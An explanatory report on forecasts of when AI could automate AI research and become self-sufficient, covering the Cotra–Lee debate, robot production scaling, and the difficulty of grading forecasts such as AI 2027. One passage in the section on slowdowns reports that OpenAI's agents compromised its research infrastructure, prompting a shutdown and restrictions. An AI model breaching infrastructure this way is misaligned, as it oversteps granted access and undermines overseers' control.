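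*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) claims that thermodynamics and Earth's limited capacity for heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. Under that assumption, electricity would run short long before heat from AI chips could noticeably warm the planet. If AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year and computing per unit of power improved by a third each year, AI's electricity use would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so at that rate they would need all of it within about eight years.

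## When AI could maintain and reproduce its own hardware

Physics would allow far more computing than AI companies do today, but people still build, power and repair the machines. Even if AI did all the research at a laboratory, it could stop within days if nobody kept the electricity on. AI development would pass the second threshold, needing no human work at all, only when machines could do these physical jobs too.

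Forecasts of when AI could maintain and reproduce its own hardware differ by decades. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* for the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%.

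### From the data centre back to the mine

Servers, cables and cooling equipment in a data centre regularly fail, and technicians find and replace the faulty parts. In the job advertisement *Data Center Operations Technician*, the employer judges technicians by how quickly they detect and repair faults, and expects them to come to the site in emergencies.

Meta is trying to give some of this work to robots. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), two-armed robots have been practising cable swaps at one of its data centres since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision, and Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet do the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Its inventory robots have grayscale cameras, so they cannot distinguish green indicator lights from red ones. Meta still wants more skilled workers and has set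 up programmes to train thousands a year. Researchers at Microsoft, who have built basic robots to maintain data centre networks, consider a fully self-maintaining data centre "many years away".

A data centre also needs continuous power. Software handles much of the moment-to-moment control of a grid, but people supervise the software, overhaul power stations, replace transformers and repair lines wherever storms bring them down.

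Chips wear out more slowly, and replacing them takes a chip factory. Lee, who says he doesn't know the industry well, expects that machines already do most of the routine work there. People are still needed because the machines break, and because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which faults. Engineers from other companies assemble the machines from precise parts, install them and return to service them. Even if AI systems ran every existing chip factory perfectly, they would eventually run out of chips if they could not build new chipmaking machines.

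Those factories also need very pure silicon, gases and chemicals. Workers at refineries and chemical plants test the batches and maintain the equipment that makes them. Workers at the mines that supply the raw materials operate and repair heavy machinery and deal with whatever it can't handle. Lee points out that if a robot can do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

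If people disappeared, the power grid might fail within days, whereas chips can run for years. AI systems would therefore need to know already how to run the grid, but if they could keep the power on, they would have time to learn chipmaking by trial and error.

### Cotra's test and her milestones

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra applied her test of self-sufficiency to a scenario in which a plague kills every human in early 2036. She thought the AI systems would probably survive and keep multiplying for centuries. She also thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years.

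The systems could at first multiply through more efficient software, but eventually they would need more chips, buildings and power. To keep growing, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this would require science and technology well beyond today's.

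Her forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and AI research at the same time, and that AI will become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that lagged.

In another essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation for any sector. At adequacy, machines can barely keep producing without people. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, because working with them reduces output by more than they contribute. The table gives an invented example of a sector that produces 100 units with both people and AI.

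| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 20 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

Farming has not reached adequacy because tractors would not move without people, even though yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess program.

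Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in production. She wrote that AI might already have reached adequacy in research, though she doubted it, and that nobody could easily tell, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely manage it. She expected parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year.

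Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. Ryan Greenblatt's corresponding medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although his later milestone also requires AI to be better than people at the work of winning wars. Production cannot reach parity before adequacy, because if losing the people stopped all output, losing the AI could not do more damage than that. Cotra's median for barely self-sufficient AI should therefore be mid-2032 or earlier.

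### Lee's case for a much longer wait

Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His main evidence is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than their early success suggested. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's pavement delivery robots working well and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, maintenance staffing and thin profit margins held them back.

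His other example is Waymo, the self-driving car company. About ten years ago, its software handled roughly 99% of situations correctly. Reaching 99.99% meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Waymo's cars now drive themselves, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

Humanoid robots would have to go through both stages. Lee thinks their hands are far worse than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. Once a prototype has all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

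### What the disagreement depends on

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how fast robots will improve once AI does the research. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. She also thinks highly capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that very capable AI would probably find some solution but thinks it might take decades. Starship and Waymo are weaker evidence on this question because people did most of their engineering.

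Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, but an industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The lower count fits a six-month doubling time, and the higher one would mean about four months if the counting methods were comparable.

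That is fast growth, but Denain and Rivière say that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The factory work that 廖 describes is mostly on trial production lines. These sales show that factories can increase robot production quickly, but they don't show that the robots can replace people.

A second disagreement is about skills that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those skills because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could relearn the rest by experiment. Companies that train AI on the most valuable jobs would leave gaps at obscure suppliers, where automation saves little, so her forecast relies heavily on AI having a general ability to learn new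 physical tasks.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether companies would replace their last human workers. Cotra expects demand for chips to create strong pressure to automate chip factories. Lee thinks it will often be cheaper to bolt a specialized robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts. He may well be right about costs, but AI could be self-sufficient while companies still employed people. It would pass Cotra's test if machines could do those workers' jobs without them, even badly and slowly.

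Lee's point about durability is harder to answer, because robots that need too much repair could not sustain themselves even slowly. Suppose robots could double their number every year if they never wore out. If they lasted five years on average, doubling would take 1.4 years, and if they lasted two years, it would take 3.6 years. If they lasted less than about 17 months on average, they would wear out faster than they could build replacements.

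### How quickly robots could build more robots

Forethought estimated that automated industry, meaning robots and the factories and machines that make them, would take about a year to double in size. It used two rough methods and assumed present physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct the work.

Forethought has more confidence in the method that treats industry as capital that produces more capital. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If all that output went into more of both, the stock would double in roughly two years. Forethought judged that superhuman AI management might shorten this doubling time by a factor of two to four, but that other considerations lengthened it.

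The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of building another one. If it worked as well as a productive manual worker and cost what robots cost today, it would need about five months. Forethought lengthened this to one or two years to allow for complications, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace the paid mental work that goes into making robots. Elsewhere, it puts the initial doubling time at "a few years", so one year is towards the fast end of what it considers likely. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double.

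*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that outside investment could make the robot population grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. It notes that fruit flies show how quickly complex things can copy themselves. That comparison doesn't account for regulatory delays, such as getting planning permission for new factories.

As factories gain experience, robots should become cheaper and their population should double faster. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The table starts with 100,000 capable robots. Its last column assumes that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 21% less time than the one before, so the doubling time halves every three doublings.

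| Robots needed | Doublings | Years at 1 year each | Years at 3 years each | Years if doublings shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6.6 | 6.6 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 100 million | 10 | 10 | 30 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40 | 4.6 |

People could also build many of the early robots. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories run by people could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If cost is not a constraint, new factories take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If people had already built 5 million capable robots and the number doubled every year, reaching 100 million would take 4.3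 years instead of 10.

AI would still need every other part of the supply chain. A hundred million robots could not keep AI running if chipmaking machines wore out and the robots could not make new ones. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment whose production improves slowly could hold back the rest. Its one-year figure is an average for manufacturing, not an estimate for the hardest parts of the supply chain.

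### Why automated research could come years earlier

AI research takes place largely on computers, and a company can copy a better AI researcher onto all its chips as soon as it has one, but robots have to be built one at a time, tested in real settings and repaired. Cotra expects automated research to produce AI that learns from far less data, which would make it easier to teach robots unfamiliar jobs. In her forecast, the main remaining work is then to install AI throughout the supply chain and build enough machines for it to control.

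A date for self-sufficiency is therefore a date for automated research plus a delay. Cotra's medians for parity are about two and a half years apart and Greenblatt's are nearly four, but Greenblatt warns that such gaps overstate the typical wait. Suppose that research and production each independently have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and that production starts when research finishes. The median date for research is one year away. The median date for finishing both is eleven years away, because there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year. The medians are ten years apart even though the median wait between the milestones is one year.

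Some estimates of the delay are much longer. In an economic model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years but all the physical work only after 92. The example assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by about 22% a year:

delay = ln(10,000,000) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

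AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the delay for a 10-million-fold increase would be 13.5 years. The factor of 10 million also looks too high, because the figure for physical work implies about 280 times as much computing power as Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole human brain, which both thinks and controls a body.

The delay may also depend on when automated research arrives. If it came in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, AI would have few useful robots to take over, and most of the factories needed to make more would not exist yet. If it came in the 2030s, people might already have built millions of robots. Greenblatt expects early automation to go with faster progress afterwards, which would shorten the delay, but even with better software, the missing mines and factories would take time to build. If automated research arrived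 three years earlier, self-sufficiency would therefore probably arrive less than three years earlier.

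## Why these forecasts are hard to check

It may take decades to find out whether Cotra or Lee was right about self-sufficient AI. Forecasts of automated research are for much earlier dates, some in 2027, but they may also be hard to score. Forecasters and their critics have checked the predictions whose dates have passed, and the results depend on who checked them and how.

### One event and no base rate

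AI research has never been automated, so forecasters have no base rate (the frequency of an event among similar past cases). They also can't check their probabilities the way a weather forecaster can, by looking back over a thousand days given a 70% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. A single outcome will provide little evidence about whose probabilities were better.

In spring 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI R&D without people by the end of 2028, and Ryan Greenblatt gave about 26% for full automation by then. Even if they had meant the same milestone, the outcome would be only weak evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Someone who had trusted both equally would end up about 70% confident in Clark if the milestone arrived in time (odds of 60 to 26), or 65% confident in Greenblatt if it didn't (odds of 74 to 40).

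Frequent revisions also make these forecasts hard to check. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to November 2027. If an AC arrives at any time between those dates, one of his forecasts will look accurate, so a fair assessment has to score all of them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's research intern

The definitions of an AC and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depend on a choice between a company's people and its AI. No company faces that choice, so outsiders have to rely on announcements to judge whether either has been built. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement shows that such announcements can settle little.

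In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Chen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal, defining a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published its own assessment.

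Much of OpenAI's evidence measures how heavily its researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end raises the figure as much as one that spends eight hours completing a useful experiment.

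OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether the agents succeeded, and left out the unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These figures fit OpenAI's definition of the goal, which allows for human direction, but they don't show that the system can work alone. FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a stricter version of the milestone, which requires an "autonomous" system. A forecaster could therefore know everything OpenAI had published and still be unsure whether the milestone had been reached. An SAR would be harder to confirm because that depends on a preference, which nobody can count, whereas outsiders could count interventions if OpenAI let them.

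### What only the companies can see

Forecasts of even simple quantities can be hard to check when companies keep the figures secret. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted the size of the largest training runs. When two of its authors checked this prediction in February 2026, their best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier. They were extremely uncertain because companies no longer disclose such figures.

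The most relevant evidence is even harder to access. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed-up. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' abilities in AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve, so public models are also becoming a poorer substitute for inside information. A company could therefore pass a milestone months before outsiders could confirm it, or announce one that outsiders couldn't disprove.

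### Rival explanations that fit the same data

Different trend lines can fit the same past scores but lead to different forecasts, as METR's plot of Anthropic's benchmark scores shows. METR fitted a line that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) matched the same scores quite well with a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

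If the earlier slope was 15 points a year in both cases, METR's line now rises by about 28 points a year and dprkay's by about 24. The two lines would take about five months to separate by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is the gap on the plot between two of Anthropic's internal models and public models with the same dates. By then it would be spring 2027, after the AI Futures Project's filtered model's median date for an SAR, February 2027.

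Forecasters can also agree about the present speed-up but disagree about a later stage, for which the speed-up provides no evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this point about the step from an SAR to AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Model treats that step as another milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect a long wait often think AI will first need data from fields outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's findings are compatible with both views, and Tadepalli concludes that they should not change the mind of anyone who holds the second view.

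### Slowdowns, and forecasts that cause them

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. The assumption is reasonable, but it lets forecasters blame a wrong forecast on a slowdown, and people may disagree about whether one occurred.

A difficult case has already occurred at OpenAI. On July 20, 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model further, and the computing power used for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by another 59% in a week. But researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of that drop.

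These restrictions could plausibly explain a forecast that was off by a month, but not one that was off by two years. It would help if forecasters stated in advance how long a pause has to last, and how much research it has to stop, before the condition fails. Forecasters who also publish a probability of a slowdown have fewer excuses, because outsiders can then score their overall probability whether or not a slowdown happens.

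A forecast can also become untestable by helping to persuade companies to slow down. Lifland and colleagues used their forecast of an SAR in 2027 to argue for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies pause and no SAR appears in 2027, nobody will know whether one would have appeared otherwise. Targets such as OpenAI's can have the opposite effect by attracting money and chips that make success more likely.

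### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed check so far compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers, and its stated aim was predictive accuracy. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later, so somewhat slower progress than the scenario described would not have surprised them.

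Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a scenario they co-wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%. At that rate, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, this period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

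The pace of progress varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that scores on a version of the programming test SWE-Bench would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The result for time horizons depended on which curve was used for comparison, because the published one contained an error. METR's 80% horizon was advancing at 66% of the published curve's pace, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model at the scenario's speed.

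The average also depended on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging over categories, but readers who preferred the other method could have concluded that the scenario was nearly on schedule.

By August the AI Futures Project had raised its February estimate to 70–90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it removed missed predictions such as the one for SWE-Bench, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

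An outsider, the consultant Johannes Haus, got a similar result. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he divided the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and until recently estimated that events were unfolding at about 70% of the scenario's pace.

| Who graded | When | Method | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Average over categories | 58–66% |
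| Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Average over individual predictions | 75% mean, 84% median |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Several, without some older predictions | 70–90% |
| Haus | Late 2026 | 66 hypotheses | about 70% |

Haus's agreement makes it less likely that the authors graded themselves generously. But he tested the same scenario, so his result does not show whether its predictions measure the right things. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI's help to researchers was only 17% of what they had predicted. One author replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since exceeded the scenario's prediction, and revenue is at least evidence that customers find AI useful. Naam compared the scenario with the length of research tasks that AI finishes inside companies.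 At 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

The scenario has been least accurate about how society would respond. In August the AI Futures Project said the scenario's largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, though it wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey question to measure this. It also found no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. This weakness matters for forecasts of actual dates because governments and the public will largely decide whether a slowdown happens.

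In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. This put AI's contribution to research ahead of schedule, when it had previously been one of the measures furthest behind. Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime, but the source of the number had changed too. The earlier grades were based on the group's own estimates of how much AI helped, while the new one relied on METR's judgement about a single company.

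### The surprise in November

The same result contradicted the group's own AI Futures Model. Less than three months earlier, the group had used the model to make new forecasts. Even the most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameters and its structure. One of their leading candidates involved coding by AI that is nearly an AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In August, Brendan Halstead had mentioned another possibility, a rumoured "pretraining overhang", meaning gains from the initial stage of training that companies had not yet used. He thought it might push progress above the trend in 2026, and the model did not account for it precisely. If, as Tadepalli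 suggested, the cause was that Anthropic's researchers received more compute for experiments, the model was less wrong about AI's contribution than it seemed.

How far should such a surprise change somebody's mind? Suppose that a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under the rival / chance under the original)

The ratio is 40/4, so the odds shift tenfold towards the rival. Someone who gave the rival a 25% chance beforehand would now give it 77%.

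But nobody observed the true speed-up. The group inferred the 1.7 from an estimate by METR. Suppose such an estimate has an 80% chance of appearing if the speed-up really is that large, and a smaller chance if it isn't. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as that smaller chance rises.

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of the estimate under the original model | Under the rival | Shift in the odds | New probability of the rival |
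|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 32% | 10 | 77% |
| 5% | 8% | 35% | 4.4 | 59% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 44% | 2.0 | 40% |

In the last row, most of the original model's 22.4% comes from false alarms, so the estimate is only weak evidence against that model. A false-alarm rate of 20% is plausible, since METR said it would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2.

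The calculation also assumes that someone wrote down the 40% before November. A modeller who already knows the answer can easily build a model that makes it likely. Lifland and colleagues filtered their own model's runs to match the new estimate instead of switching to a rival model. A result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model's structure, which filtering cannot correct.

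### METR's pilot study

Another approach is to ask forecasters beforehand which evidence would change their minds. METR (2025) did this in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how likely AI progress was to triple in speed over some two-year period before 2029. Specialists and superforecasters nearly agreed once they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected AI to pass it by 2027. Results on month-long projects are much better evidence for settling the disagreement between the two groups than another record on short tasks. The six-day shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are a step towards such a test.

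None of the evidence METR proposed settled the question of what would happen to society. The study asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Their forecasts remained far apart even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI. Many specialists took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

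The study also shows how hard it is to write a question about AI progress that somebody can later resolve. It measured progress by effective compute, and a hypothetical panel of experts would use economic value to judge when two very different models perform equally well. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

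The main question will come due at the end of 2028, so the last two-year period that could count is about to begin. It has to contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. If the first year brings two years' worth, roughly the pace METR found at Anthropic, the second will have to bring four. (METR compared Anthropic with a later and possibly faster period, so the requirement may be somewhat easier than this.)

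### How earlier forecasts fared

Many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

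| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, largest AI company's annualized revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
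| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses. He assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might revert to the older trend, and he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise quickly.

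The forecasts erred in both directions. Volunteers in the survey for 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-Bench by the end of that year, and the best model got 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The record therefore supports moving cautious forecasts of benchmarks and revenue earlier, but it is weaker evidence about work that is harder to measure, and none of these predictions was about AI doing research without people.

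When Altman announced OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, the date was 29 months away. By Todd's rule, what company leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say, which would put the automated researcher between March 2028 and January 2033. The rule is based on promises for the next few months and may not hold for a target this far ahead, but the range is a useful correction to the single date.

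### What would make a forecast easier to check

Dated intermediate predictions let people find errors in a forecast before its final date. Within two months of forecasting the time horizon for the end of 2026, Cotra could see that her median of 24 hours was probably too low. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, and she had estimated a one-in-five chance that they would exceed that level. An outcome with those odds justifies adjusting a forecasting method but not abandoning it.

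Forecasters can derive such predictions from their existing models. Kokotajlo's estimates in the August update by Lifland and colleagues imply a coding uplift of 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If the uplift turned out to be only 3 in June, the doubling time would have been ten months instead of five, and the forecast for an AC would have to move much later.

A long-range forecast can also be wrong about one input and right about others. In 2020, Cotra came close in forecasting spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Checking the inputs separately revealed this error long before 2050, the forecast's median date.

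Milestones should also depend on observable things. A forecaster could predict how often researchers have to intervene in tasks of a given length, or what share of agents' work goes into deciding what to study, instead of asking whether a company would prefer to keep its researchers or its AI. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced in August 2026. Both numbers would have to change greatly before AI could do research alone. OpenAI has said that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

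A company's numbers are more useful if someone outside it can verify them. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, but they know how much they have to take on trust. Repeating the assessment every few months with the same methods would show whether the acceleration is growing.

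Outside critics can improve a forecast before events test it. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some points from titotal, a pseudonymous critic, helped the group develop the next version. Independent graders like Haus can likewise improve the scoring of a forecast's results, provided that the forecaster fixes the rules early. If *AI 2027* had specified in April 2025 how to weight its predictions, nobody could have moved its score from 58% to 84% by choosing the weights later.
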